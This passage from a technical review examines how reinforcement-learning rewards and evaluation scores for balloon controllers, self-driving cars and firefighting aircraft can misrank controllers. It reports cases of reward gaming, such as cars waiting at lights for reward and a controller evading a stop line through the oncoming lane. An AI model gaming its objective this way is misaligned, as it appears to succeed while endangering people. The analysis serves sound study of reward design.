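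| | The other controller earns a higher return | The other controller earns the same return or less |
|---|---|---|
| **It does better on the mission** | The learned controller is under-optimised. | The reward fails to favour the better controller. |
| **It does worse on the mission** | The reward favours the worse controller, so better training could do harm. | The comparison reveals no fault. |

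The balloon planner belongs in the top left cell. The hypothetical delivery robots belong in the top right cell if A is the learned controller, because B completed more deliveries but earned less reward.

The top row is an old test, which Ng applies in *Advice for applying Machine Learning* to a helicopter that flies worse than its human pilot. If the learned controller flies well in simulation but badly in reality, the simulator is at fault. Otherwise, the engineer calculates the training cost of the human's flying. If that is lower than the controller's cost, the learning algorithm has failed to minimise the cost, and if it isn't, the cost function is wrong. Ng (2018) points out in *Machine Learning Yearning* that the human pilot only has to be better than the learned controller, not perfect.

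Watching only the learned controller may not reveal the cause. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, gives an example from a teaching program in which an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid to reach a goal worth 10. Each ordinary step carries a penalty of 0.1, and entering either of two pits ends the run, normally with a penalty of 10. If a student changes the pit's value to +5 or +20, the agent learns to enter the pits in both cases.

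The two cases need opposite repairs. The goal is eight steps from the start and the nearest pit is four. With the program's discount factor of 0.95, the returns are:

| Value of a pit | Return for going to a pit | Return for going to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | 5 × 0.95³ − 0.29 = 4.0 | 6.4 |
| +20 | 20 × 0.95³ − 0.29 = 16.9 | 6.4 |

The goal is worth more than the pit until the pit's value reaches about 7.8. At a pit value of +5, the agent dives into pits only because it hasn't explored enough, and more exploration would fix this. At +20, the pit is the most rewarding destination, so better training would only make the agent reach it more consistently.

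A computer can calculate the best possible controller for a grid this small. Robot designers rarely have the best possible controller, so they have to use whatever better one they can find, such as a planner, a human operator or an older system.

The result also depends on how the return is calculated. The learning algorithm tried to maximise the discounted return, so the scores should use the same discounting. Pasetsky and colleagues instead added up the undiscounted reward over two days. With three-minute steps, a discount factor of 0.99 would give a horizon of only five hours. A controller could be excellent over five hours and still earn less over two days, because it drained its battery or drifted into a part of the sky with no good winds. In that case, the fault would lie with the discount factor rather than the training.

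The other controller also needs to work from the same information as the learned one. If the balloon planner had known the true winds, its higher reward would have been little evidence that Perciatelli44 could do better with a forecast.

Even a clear result in the top left cell shows only that the reward ranked the two tested controllers correctly. The reward might still favour a worse controller that nobody has tried, such as the invented one that hovered just outside the radius. It might also rank every controller correctly and still be hard to learn from, as a reward given only at the end of a successful run can be. So although Pasetsky and colleagues are right that Loon's reward was a reasonable proxy for time on station, a different reward might have trained a better controller.

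### Network, training or simulator

Pasetsky and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for Perciatelli44's lower score. Its network may be unable to represent a strategy as good as the planner's, or its training may not have found the best strategy the network can represent. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

A third possibility is that Perciatelli44 was closer to the best possible controller in the conditions for which Loon trained it. Loon trained its controllers in its own private simulator, which generates winds differently from the public one used in this comparison.

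Pasetsky and colleagues estimate from published results that a fine-tuned version of Perciatelli44 would spend between 34% and 38% of the time on station, compared with 31.8% for the original. If fine-tuning kept the same network, as it normally does, the network could perform better than it did after its original training, and further training would account for between two and six of the 7.7 points. The estimate is rough because Google hasn't released the fine-tuned version and the published figures come from different tests.

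Pasetsky and colleagues propose training Perciatelli44's network to imitate the planner, as a more direct experiment. If the copy performs as well as the planner, the network was good enough and the original training was at fault. A failure would be less conclusive. They would take it as a sign that the network is too limited, but a copy that makes a small mistake may drift into a situation missing from the planner's demonstrations, and then make a larger one. The planner also starts each new plan partly from its previous one, which isn't among the network's inputs.

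### When the forecast is worse

The planner's lead depends on how accurate its wind estimate is. Pasetsky and colleagues increased the simulated forecast errors and ran both controllers on 100 seeds at each error level. The planner's advantage shrank as the errors grew, and Perciatelli44 overtook it when they reached about three times their normal size.

The planner chooses its route as if the estimated winds were certain, so a large error can make a bad plan look excellent. Similarly, planning 24 hours ahead instead of 12 took more computing time and gave worse results, even with normal forecast errors. Perciatelli44 doesn't calculate a route, and its software caps very high wind speeds before they reach the network, which may keep unusual winds from producing unusual behaviour. The researchers suggest giving the planner the uncertainty of each wind estimate, which the simulator's forecast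 correction can already supply.

The planner needs about 120 times as much computing time per step, but this is less of a problem because a balloon needs a command only every three minutes. At 0.131 seconds per command, one computer like the researchers' could direct more than a thousand balloons from the ground. The difference would matter more on a small onboard processor, or for a robot that needs 50 commands a second.

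Nobody knows how often a real flight would encounter forecast errors three times as large as the simulator's. Schuler and colleagues report that the wind at a given height can blow opposite to the forecast direction. Perciatelli44 has flown in such winds over the Pacific, while the planner's results all come from simulation.

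## Self-driving cars: what a reward says a crash is worth

Keeping a balloon near its station is mostly a single aim, so Loon's reward could stay close to the mission metric. A car has to make progress without crashing, so its reward needs a number for each. Together, these numbers determine how many metres of progress or seconds of delay count as much as a crash. Anyone can calculate this from the reward formula before training a controller. Tests of frozen controllers on whole routes then measure how the cars drive, but the test scores also depend on how much each crash counts.

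### Crashing halfway or staying parked

Knox and colleagues audited 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and judged that 13 clearly used shaping rewards. Some rewarded a car for passing other vehicles. Others penalised it for changing lanes, steering away from straight ahead or having its turn signal on. Each term is a guess about how good drivers behave, and exceptions are easy to think of. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably.

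The team examined ten of the papers in detail and could score nine of their rewards on three imaginary drives. The car drives perfectly until it crashes halfway in the first, stays parked in the second, and reaches its destination in the third. The table gives the undiscounted returns for six of the nine.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Reach destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
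| City driving (2020) | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(For the crash in a crowd, the paper prints −516, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Its later figures match −2,342.)

Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher return for crashing than for staying parked. One of the seven came from a racing game, where Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards don't apply. In the other six, the usual cause is that small rewards for progress or speed add up over a drive, while the crash penalty is subtracted only once. The 2017 reward gives 1 per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for wrecking the car, the same amount it gives for 0.02 millimetres of progress.

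Penalties for delay have a similar effect. The roundabout reward subtracts 1 for each second that the car stands still and 10 for a collision. If something blocks the road until the 50-second time limit, the car loses fewer points by hitting it immediately than by waiting. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) warns of this outcome and also criticises fixed penalties, which subtract the same amount for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. The crowd reward avoids this because its penalty rises with the square of the speed.

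Reaching the destination earns the highest return under all nine rewards, so despite these rankings, a trained controller that can get there safely gains nothing by crashing. The weight a reward gives to a crash matters when safety competes with progress, such as when a car could either drive slowly in fog or wait for it to clear.

### From a penalty to kilometres per crash

Knox and colleagues tested the two remaining rewards by asking how often a car may crash before it would do better to stay parked. They looked for the indifference point, which is the success rate $p$ at which driving and parking have the same expected return:

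$$G(\text{idle}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

For the crowd reward, $p$ is 0.96, or about 25 successful trips for each crash. To convert this into a distance, they counted half a trip for the crashed drive:

$$\text{km per crash} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac12\right) \times \text{trip length}.$$

The trips in the crowd are only 40 m long, so driving earns more reward than parking even if the car crashes once every 1.02 km. Under the intersection reward, driving earns more even if the car crashes once every 0.11 km.

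For comparison, the researchers estimated that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 travels about 2,000 km per crash. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than that. To get the estimate, they took the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group and multiplied it by 37 to account for a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more. The comparison is rough because police reports miss many small collisions and the researchers had to guess the trip length for several papers, but these errors are unlikely to explain a 2,000-fold gap.

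The same calculation works for controller A, the faster of the two invented delivery robots. Give staying parked a value of 0. With the original crash penalty of 50, A earns 350 on a crashed run, so even a certain crash beats parking. A penalty of about 706 was enough to put A level with the safer controller B. At that penalty, a crashed run earns about −306 and a completed one still earns 800, so

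$$p = \frac{306}{800 + 306} = 0.28,$$

which corresponds to one crash per 0.9 km. A reward can therefore rank two controllers correctly and still favour driving at a crash rate that no operator would accept.

For any penalty $P$ above 400, this formula simplifies to $P/800$ km per crash. Because A crashes once every 9.5 km, the penalty would have to exceed 7,600 before the reward favoured leaving A parked. Raising the threshold to the drunk teenager's 2,000 km per crash would require a penalty of 1.6 million.

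Knox and colleagues suggest choosing such numbers by expressing every part of the reward in money. Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life was $11.6 million in 2020. At that value, if deaths are the only cost, a trip worth $2 per kilometre to everyone involved is worthwhile only if driving causes fewer than one death per 5.8 million km. Discomfort and broken traffic laws are harder to price, but people could at least debate the prices.

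### Can a heavy penalty teach a car not to move?

An untrained controller crashes constantly. If each crash subtracts 1.6 million points, the controller can increase its return most easily by moving less, and it may learn to stay parked before it learns to steer. A researcher could therefore defend a low penalty as the only way to get the car moving.

Knox and colleagues reply that choosing a low penalty confuses the task with the training method. How well a car currently drives affects whether a given penalty stops it from driving, but not what crash rate is acceptable. They suggest fixing the true penalty first, then either starting from a controller that can already drive or gradually raising the training penalty to its true value. The low early penalty is then a temporary shaping reward, and once it is gone, it can't change which controller is best. The answer is reasonable, but they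 left it to future work to show that training succeeds this way.

### A driving score that rewarded stopping early

Auditing a reward can't measure how well a trained controller drives. For that, researchers freeze the controller and score it on complete routes. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, has a public leaderboard for this purpose. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines the infraction penalty in

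$$\text{driving score} = \text{route completion} \times \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j},$$

where route completion is a percentage, $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$, and $p_j$ is a factor below 1. The leaderboard scores each route separately and then averages the results.

This system metric is still a proxy for good driving. Suppose a controller commits four infractions, spread evenly along a route, and each multiplies the score by 0.6. It scores 100 × 0.6⁴ = 13.0 if it drives to the end, but 50 × 0.6² = 18.0 if it stops halfway, after two infractions. Stopping halfway therefore scores higher, although passengers would consider it worse.

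The effect grows with the length of the route. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) estimates the score for a controller that meets 90 dangerous situations on a route and handles each one correctly 84% of the time. If each failure multiplies the score by 0.65, the controller averages 0.6 points out of 100. On the same assumptions, it would average about 7 points if it stopped after the first fifth of every route.

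CARLA acknowledged that entrants could gain by finding the best moment to stop, and changed the formula. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the new infraction penalty as

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j},$$

where $c_j$ is larger for more serious infractions. With $c_j$ = 2/3, a single infraction still multiplies the score by 0.6, but each further one takes away a smaller share.

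| | Old formula | New formula |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the end, four infractions | 13.0 | 27.3 |
| Stop halfway, two infractions | 18.0 | 21.4 |

If infractions are spread evenly along a route, driving farther now always raises the score. Stopping early can still give a higher score when the danger lies ahead. For example, a car that has completed 90% of a route without an infraction has 90 points, but if it would crash once at the last junction, finishing would lower its score to 60.

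The driving score also fails the first test that Knox and colleagues applied to rewards, because a car that crashes halfway scores 50 × 0.6 = 30, while a parked car scores 0. That ranking is acceptable in a contest between simulated drivers, where nobody gets hurt and there is no way to judge the driving of a car that never moves, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a car is ready for the road.

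They also object to route completion itself. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway and one that cancels half of its trips but finishes the rest both complete 50% of the distance, though most people would choose the second.

### nuPlan and its missing red lights

The nuPlan simulator replays 15-second scenes from recorded drives, with a controller in place of the human driver. Its score is a weighted average of four measures, multiplied by further factors for the most serious failures. The weights are 5 for keeping enough time to avoid a collision, 5 for progress, 4 for obeying the speed limit and 2 for comfort. Causing a collision or failing to make progress reduces the score for the scene to zero. Since a crash scores the same as staying parked, driving with any chance of success scores higher on average than staying parked.

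nuPlan doesn't count running a red light as a failure. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, point out that running one can even help, because braking hard lowers the comfort score and waiting lowers progress. In CARLA, the same act costs nearly as much as hitting another vehicle. A controller tuned perfectly for one benchmark would therefore drive badly on the other.

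Official road statistics have similar problems. California requires companies to report how far their cars drive per disengagement, which is when the automated system switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues observe that a cautious safety driver prevents collisions but makes this figure worse, and that the figure isn't adjusted for how difficult the roads were.

### CaRL: a simple reward that needed large batches

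Jaeger and colleagues asked whether a reward close to the driving score could replace the usual mixture of shaped terms. Roach, the most popular learned CARLA driver, used such a mixture. Hand-written rules calculated a desired speed, position and direction at every moment, and the car earned more reward the closer it came to them.

This reward created a loophole at traffic lights. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car receives the full speed reward. CARLA's lights are red for long periods and green for short ones. Some controllers learned to stay stopped when the light turned green and wait for the next red. Many stopped doing this with further training, but they still slowed down when approaching a green light.

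The replacement reward at each step is

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{i,t} - T,$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed during that step. The factors $p_{i,t}$ reduce the reward for lesser faults. Speeding lowers it gradually, reaching zero at 8 km/h over the limit, and driving in the oncoming lane reduces it to zero. A collision or a red-light violation ends the run and subtracts $T$ = 1. A whole route is worth only 100 points, so a car can't earn more by waiting.

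Which reward worked better depended on the mini-batch size, the number of recorded steps the algorithm uses for each update to the network.

| Driving score | 256 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's shaped reward | 34 | 2 |
| Route-completion reward | 21 | 38 |

With 1,024 steps, the Roach controllers learned to stand still on many routes, which earned them good rewards for position and direction. A team that tried only the usual 256 steps would have concluded that shaping was better. Booth and colleagues similarly found that results in their gridworld depended on training settings.

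The simple reward's best result was only 4 points above the shaped reward's. The main advantage of the simple reward was that it worked with large batches, which let the researchers collect data from many copies of the simulator at once. Training for 300 million steps instead of 10 million, with a still larger batch, raised the driving score from 31 to 64. The next table compares the final controller, CaRL, with others on 36 routes, using the old scoring formula.

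| Controller | Method | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 100% |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% |
| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 39% |

The simulator gave all five exact information about the surrounding traffic. PDM-Lite also knew which dangerous situation was coming and had special rules for some situations, so its lead doesn't show that a rule-based driver would do better on a real street. PDM-Lite hit other vehicles half as often as CaRL, though CaRL drove 31% faster.

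The driving score can fall even when safety improves. When the researchers gave the controller a wider view of the road and stopped marking its route outside intersections, vehicle collisions fell from 1.41 to 0.91 on the benchmark's measure. The driving score also fell, from 41 to 31, because the car took more wrong turns. They kept the change, and longer training recovered much of the lost route completion.

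Under CaRL's reward, a drive that ends in a crash halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points and a parked car earns 0, so this reward also fails the parking test. Most of the loss from a crash is the progress that the car can no longer make. The discount factor of 0.99, at ten decisions a second, limits that loss to roughly the next ten seconds of driving, or about 5 points on a 1 km route at CaRL's average speed of 16.4 km/h. Jaeger and colleagues kept the crash penalty $T$ small so that a beginner wouldn't learn to stay parked.

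They argue that the reward and the driving score have the same best outcome, a complete route without infractions. That is true, but the two measures can still rank imperfect controllers differently. Suppose one car stops safely halfway, and another covers 60% of the route before a crash leaves it stuck. The first car gets 50 points on both measures, while the second gets 59 on the training reward and 36 on the driving score.

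### Adapting the reward to another score

On nuPlan, a car that finishes its route before the 15 seconds are over can earn no more reward, so a later crash doesn't lower its total. Jaeger and colleagues found that their controllers drove aggressively to make quick progress and did less to avoid collisions. The researchers therefore gave 60 of the 100 available points for surviving to the end of the scene and 40 for progress. A parked car now earns 60 points, more than the roughly 50 earned by one that crashes halfway. The indifference point is still less than one successful trip per crash.

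This controller scored 90.6 in traffic that reacts to the car, compared with 92.1 for the best rule-based system. Another version, trained for twice as many steps on a reward with the same weights as the nuPlan score, reached 93.1. The researchers don't recommend that reward in general, because a stationary car can collect the points for safe distance, speed and comfort, which make up 11 of the total weight of 16. In early CARLA experiments, this reward led to worse driving. The problem is less serious in nuPlan because each scene starts with the car already moving at the human driver's speed.

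Both nuPlan versions trained without a penalty for running red lights, because the nuPlan score doesn't count these violations and the recordings contain many apparent ones, some of them labelling errors. A high nuPlan score is therefore no evidence that a car stops at red lights.

Comparisons with human drivers also depend on how the simulator replays the recorded drives. nuPlan uses a steering program that follows each recording imperfectly. In traffic that doesn't react, the human drives scored 93.5 with this program, slightly below the tuned controller's 93.9. With a more accurate program, the same human drives scored 96.2.

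### Self-play with thousands of different drivers

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained their controller through self-play, in traffic made up of copies of itself. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 worlds at once with up to 150 road users in each. One network controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The team estimated the cost at less than $5 per million km, which puts the full run under $8,000.

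The reward covered reaching goals, avoiding collisions and staying in the lane, with penalties for running red lights or stop signs and for harsh acceleration. The researchers drew random weights for these terms for every road user and gave the weights to the network as inputs. As a result, some simulated drivers were cautious and others were likely to run red lights. Drivers could not see each other's weights, so they had to cope with unpredictable neighbours. After training, a user can make the controller more or less cautious by changing the reward weights it receives, without retraining it.

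This approach separates learning to drive from deciding what a crash is worth, but someone still has to choose the weights for the final test. Jaeger and colleagues consider it wasteful because the network has to learn many driving styles when the user wants one. Their tuned nuPlan controller scored 93.1, close to the self-play controller's 93.8, with a thousandth of the recorded steps. But the two projects needed similar computing power overall, because Gigaflow simulates each step much faster.

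The same self-play controller beat the previous best on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator built from recordings by the robotaxi company Waymo. It had not trained on any of the recorded human driving. Its developers reviewed all 187 of its collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes and judged that it could have avoided only five. In most of the others, a simulated car swerved into it or the scene began with a collision. Scores this close to the maximum depend heavily on faults in the benchmark. Jaeger and colleagues add that the Waymax tests took route information from the recorded human drive, which could reveal the right lane.

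In a longer test inside Gigaflow, the cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. For comparison, the researchers cite 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers and 24,800 km per crash in a study of San Francisco. The human figures differ so widely because they depend on the place and on which crashes are counted. The simulated conditions were also favourable, since every car ran the same controller with weights that put safety first, and the team had reduced the random disturbances used in training.

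### A reproduction scores 23 instead of 92

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu. They trained two networks, each a tenth of the size of the original, on far less driving. The better driver of the two trained on 57 simulated years of driving and scored 23 on Longest6, a set of long CARLA routes, compared with 92 for the original.

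Much of the gap came from differences between the training reward and CARLA's rules. The researchers gave no penalty for passing a stop sign, because their map didn't distinguish stop signs from the more common yield signs. They watched 117 stop-sign violations. The car had nobody to yield to in 62% of them and yielded in the wrong place in 24%. The remaining 14% were dangerous.

They also inspected 110 red-light violations. About 84% happened when the light changed after the car had crossed the stop line, which CARLA penalizes but their reward did not. The other 16% were reward hacking. The simulated stop line covered only the car's own lane, so the controller drove around it through the oncoming lane. This brought no penalty in training but was far more dangerous than the violation the reward was meant to prevent.

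The old driving score ranked the team's two networks oddly. On another set of CARLA routes, one network completed 52% of the distance and scored 27, while the other completed 80% and scored only 17. The second network also hit other vehicles less often and almost never left the road. It scored lower because of red-light violations, but most of the red-light violations the researchers inspected were disagreements about timing.

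In Waymax, by contrast, the reproduction's combined score was close to the original's, 96.4 compared with 99.2, even though the reproduction collided about five times as often, in 2.20% of scenes rather than 0.43%.

Sisask and colleagues also measured how the penalty for a crash changed behaviour. They gave each simulated driver a random collision weight between 0 and 1. Drivers earned 0.25 points for each waypoint and reached one about every five seconds. In a crash at 36 km/h, a driver with the highest weight lost 2 points, the amount it would earn in 40 seconds of progress. A driver with a weight of 0.1 lost less than it earned for one waypoint. Drivers with weights below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only 19% of randomly chosen pairs would include such a driver.

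Drivers with a very low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the penalty above a quarter of the maximum made no visible difference. This supports Knox and colleagues' concern about rewards that penalize crashes very lightly. It also suggests that once the penalty is high enough, further improvement has to come from better training or a more capable network.

Behaviour that the reward neither rewarded nor penalised was inconsistent. In 63 tests at intersections, two cars approached on a collision course, one of them facing a stop line. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the stop line from the controller changed the outcome in only one test. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped 39% of the time.

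The researchers propose new penalties for some of these faults, but they haven't found a general rule for deciding whether a car has yielded properly. Human driving data may teach cars behaviour that the reward can't specify. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that cars trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably around people, and adds a reward for driving like a human, calculated by a model trained on recorded traffic. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) combines self-play with a small amount of human driving data.

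Researchers still compare newer work with Gigaflow. *TerraZero* (2026), which introduces a rival simulator, calls it the most comprehensive demonstration of self-play driving but notes that it trained entirely on synthetic maps. Gigaflow's controller also received the positions of other road users as numbers, so it never had to find them in a camera image. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to simulated camera images. All of these driving scores come from simulation, and Sisask and colleagues consider their controller's collision rate still too high for the streets of Tartu.

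## Firefighting aircraft: a mission reward tested in unfamiliar scenarios

The reward used to train self-driving cars usually has a different formula from the score used to test them. In *Brittle by Design*, Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026) removed most of that difference for a simulated fleet of firefighting aircraft by using the change in the mission score at each step as the reward. Even so, a coordinator trained on an easy scenario did no better than random tactics in a harder one.

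### Ten aircraft and 17 tactics

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) built the simulator. *Sensitivity analysis of aerial wildfire fighting tactics with heterogeneous fleets* (Cigal, Naeem and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare ways of fighting fires. The simulator divides a 10 by 10 km area into cells such as town, forest, grass, road and water. Fire spreads between cells at a speed that depends on fuel, terrain and weather.

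The fleet has five seaplanes and five electric vertical-takeoff aircraft. A seaplane carries 1,300 kg and can fly for seven hours, but it needs a long stretch of open water to refill. An electric aircraft carries 360 kg and can fly for only 27 minutes, but it can refill at a pond close to the fire.

The learned controller, called the coordinator, assigns each aircraft a tactic every ten minutes. Its inputs are 49 numbers describing the scenario, the weather and the fire, plus the position of each aircraft. Most tactics combine three choices:

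- what to protect: towns, water sources, highly flammable vegetation or slopes that the fire could climb
- whether to pick a new target once the old one has burnt or gone out, or to follow the fastest-spreading part of the fire nearby
- whether to drop water on the flames or along the edge of the fire

These combine to make 16 tactics, and the seventeenth is to help build a line around the whole fire. Each aircraft then chooses its own target within its tactic. A run ends when the fleet contains the fire, when the fire leaves the area, or after 24 hours.

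### A reward that adds up to the mission score

Engineers call a measure of how well a system achieves its purpose a measure of effectiveness, or MoE. DOT&E's *Quantitative Mission-focused Measures*, guidance from the US Defense Department's testing office, recommends measuring whether the mission succeeds, not the technical performance of one subsystem. The firefighting study uses

$$\text{MoE}_t = 1 - \frac14\left(\frac{A_t}{A_{\max}} + \frac{C_t}{C_{\max}} + \frac{E_t}{E_{\max}} + \frac{D_t}{D_{\max}}\right) - X_t,$$

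where $A_t$ is the area burnt by time $t$, $C_t$ is the cost of the damage, $E_t$ is the emissions and $D_t$ is the number of deaths. Each is divided by the most that the scenario allows. $X_t$ is 1 if the fire has left the area and 0 otherwise. The score runs from −1 to 1.

The reward is $r_t = \text{MoE}_t - \text{MoE}_{t-1}$, so without discounting the rewards over a run add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \text{MoE}_T - \text{MoE}_0.$$

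The starting value depends only on damage done before the fleet arrives. The undiscounted return therefore ranks coordinators exactly as the final MoE does.

Training used a discount factor of 0.99, so the discounted return still differs slightly from the MoE. The penalty for an escape three hours after the fleet arrives counts for 84% of its full value, but after 20 hours it counts for only 30%. Suppose one coordinator lets 40% of fires escape, always after three hours, and another lets 60% escape, always after 20 hours. If the other damage is equal, the second has the higher discounted return because it loses an average of 0.18 points to escapes, compared with 0.34 for the first. Its average MoE, however, is 0.2 lower. Nothing in the results suggests that training exploited this difference.

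The MoE is also a debatable summary of what people want from a fire service. In the Palisades scenario, set in coastal California, $D_{\max}$ is 300,000, so an escape lowers the score as much as 1.2 million deaths would, four times the maximum. The 12 deaths that the study attributes to the real Palisades fire of January 2025 would lower the MoE by 0.00001. In the Pyrenees scenario, $D_{\max}$ is 10,000, so each death counts 30 times as much.

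The escape penalty is useful because the simulation stops when the fire leaves the area and doesn't count any later damage. Without the penalty, a fire that escaped quickly could score better than one that the fleet fought all day.

Another team could reasonably choose a different formula. *Grand Challenge Project Description* (Kalliatakis, Naeem and Cigal, 2025) sets out an earlier MoE for a student competition that used the same simulator. This MoE gave 40% of the weight to the cost of buying and running the fleet and had no term for deaths or escapes. Those choices suit a contest to design affordable aircraft, but not the coordination of an existing fleet.

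### When the mission score is hard to learn from

A reward can match the mission score and still train a poor controller. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, simulated teams of four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft. At each step, every member received the same reward, the negative of the amount of burning added in that step. Over a run, these rewards sum to the negative of the final burn score.

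Other teams trained with a separate reward for each member, based on how much burning its firefighting action had prevented. To calculate this, the simulator replayed each step without that action, keeping the random events the same. These teams had a final burn score of 20.9%, compared with 26.6% for the shared reward (lower is better), and they did better in all eight pairs of training runs. They also did better on the shared reward itself, so the teams trained on it were under-optimised by the test described for the balloons. A shared reward doesn't separate a bulldozer's contribution from that of the aircraft. Çetinkaya and colleagues' coordinator likewise receives a single reward for the tactics of ten aircraft, but they didn't test separate rewards.

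A reward for the final outcome can also work better than a more detailed one. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained drone controllers to win races against each other. These controllers transferred to real drones more reliably than controllers trained without opponents on a progress reward.

### Three coordinators on the same fires

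Çetinkaya and colleagues trained one coordinator on the Palisades, one on the Pyrenees and one on both. Each trained on 150,000 simulated fires, which started at random points in a 4 km² region. The researchers then fixed the parameters and tested each coordinator on 1,000 fires per scenario, with the same starting points and weather for all three. For the tests, they added a third scenario, the Greek island of Salamis, which they had not used in training.

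They compared the coordinators with two baselines. One gives each aircraft a new random tactic every ten minutes. The other always sends the electric aircraft to protect water sources and the seaplanes to protect towns.

| | Palisades: contained | Palisades: mean MoE | Pyrenees: contained | Pyrenees: mean MoE | Salamis: mean MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Palisades | 98.1% | 0.972 | 6.2% | −0.113 | 0.381 |
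| Trained on Pyrenees | 95.5% | 0.943 | 15.5% | 0.017 | 0.785 |
| Trained on both | – | 0.973 | – | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Fixed tactics | 87.4% | 0.853 | 7.5% | −0.088 | 0.588 |
| Random tactics | 87.9% | 0.860 | 5.5% | −0.122 | 0.420 |

In the Palisades, the local specialist coordinator let 19 fires in 1,000 escape, compared with 121 for random tactics. In the Pyrenees, the same coordinator did not differ significantly from random tactics and was significantly worse than the fixed rule. On Salamis, its average was below those of both random tactics and the fixed rule.

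In the Palisades scenario, the Pyrenees specialist had about three quarters of the Palisades specialist's lead over random tactics. The study twice calls the gap between the two specialists there insignificant, but the 95% interval from its paired test, 0.013 to 0.045, excludes zero. The coordinator trained on both scenarios matched each specialist in its own scenario, without any extra training fires.

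Training raised the share of contained fires by about ten percentage points in both the Palisades and Pyrenees scenarios, so tactics seem to have decided a similar number of fires in each. This seems to count against Çetinkaya and colleagues' suggestion that the Palisades scenario is too forgiving to teach good tactics because random ones usually succeed. The Pyrenees scenario may still give more feedback in other ways, since escaped fires there also did slightly less damage under the trained coordinator. Two training scenarios are too few to separate the effect of difficulty from the effects of terrain or wind.

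Part of the failure could also come from the network's inputs. Three inputs identify the scenario, and the one for the Pyrenees was always zero while the Palisades specialist trained. Switching it on for the test could have disturbed the network's output. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the Pyrenees specialist still performed adequately when tested with the Palisades input switched on for the first time.

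The large differences are convincing, but the small ones are less so. The coordinator trained on both scenarios beat the Pyrenees specialist by 0.015 on their pooled results. That gap was statistically significant in the paired test for these two coordinators, but the team trained only one coordinator of each kind, and another training run could easily change so small a gap.

### What a score below zero means

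The same coordinator, with the same aircraft and tactics, scored MoEs of 0.943 and 0.017 in different scenarios. In the Pyrenees, it contained nearly three times as many fires as random tactics did. Çetinkaya and colleagues therefore attribute the low scores to a fleet too small for the scenario, not to poor coordination.

Average scores fall below zero mainly because each escape subtracts 1, so zero does not separate good coordination from bad. With those penalties added back, the averages in the Pyrenees are 0.86 for the local specialist and 0.82 for random tactics.

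The next table compares the coordinator trained on both scenarios with the better of the two baselines, which show how the same fleet would have performed without it. Adverse weather was 5 °C hotter than normal, with humidity 10 percentage points lower and 20% more wind. Mild weather was cooler, damper and less windy than normal.

| Scenario and weather | Coordinator | Better baseline | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
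| Palisades, mild | about 0.995 | about 0.995 | about 0 |
| Palisades, normal | 0.973 | 0.860 | 0.113 |
| Palisades, adverse | 0.380 | 0.148 | 0.232 |
| Salamis, normal | 0.824 | 0.588 | 0.236 |
| Pyrenees, mild | 0.365 | 0.265 | 0.100 |
| Pyrenees, normal | 0.018 | −0.088 | 0.106 |
| Pyrenees, adverse | −0.144 | −0.183 | 0.039 |

The coordinator scores highest in mild Palisades weather, where it makes no difference because any tactics work. Its lead there doubles in adverse weather, although its score falls by more than half. In adverse Pyrenees weather, most fires escape whatever the coordinator does. Dahmann and Parasidis (2024), in *Mission Engineering*, describe the same practice of comparing against a baseline in US defence planning, where analysts first calculate the mission metrics for the existing forces and then repeat the simulation with the proposed change.

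A baseline is only useful if it performs reasonably well. *Spatiotemporal Wildfire Prediction and Reinforcement Learning for Helitack Suppression* (2026) reports that 1,529 cells burnt with a trained helicopter controller, compared with 4,931 under a rule that drops water without observing the fire. Almost any controller that can locate the fire should beat that rule. Çetinkaya and colleagues acknowledge that their own fixed rule is not a validated model of expert practice. It did slightly worse than random tactics in the Palisades, so a skilled human dispatcher might do much better than the rule.

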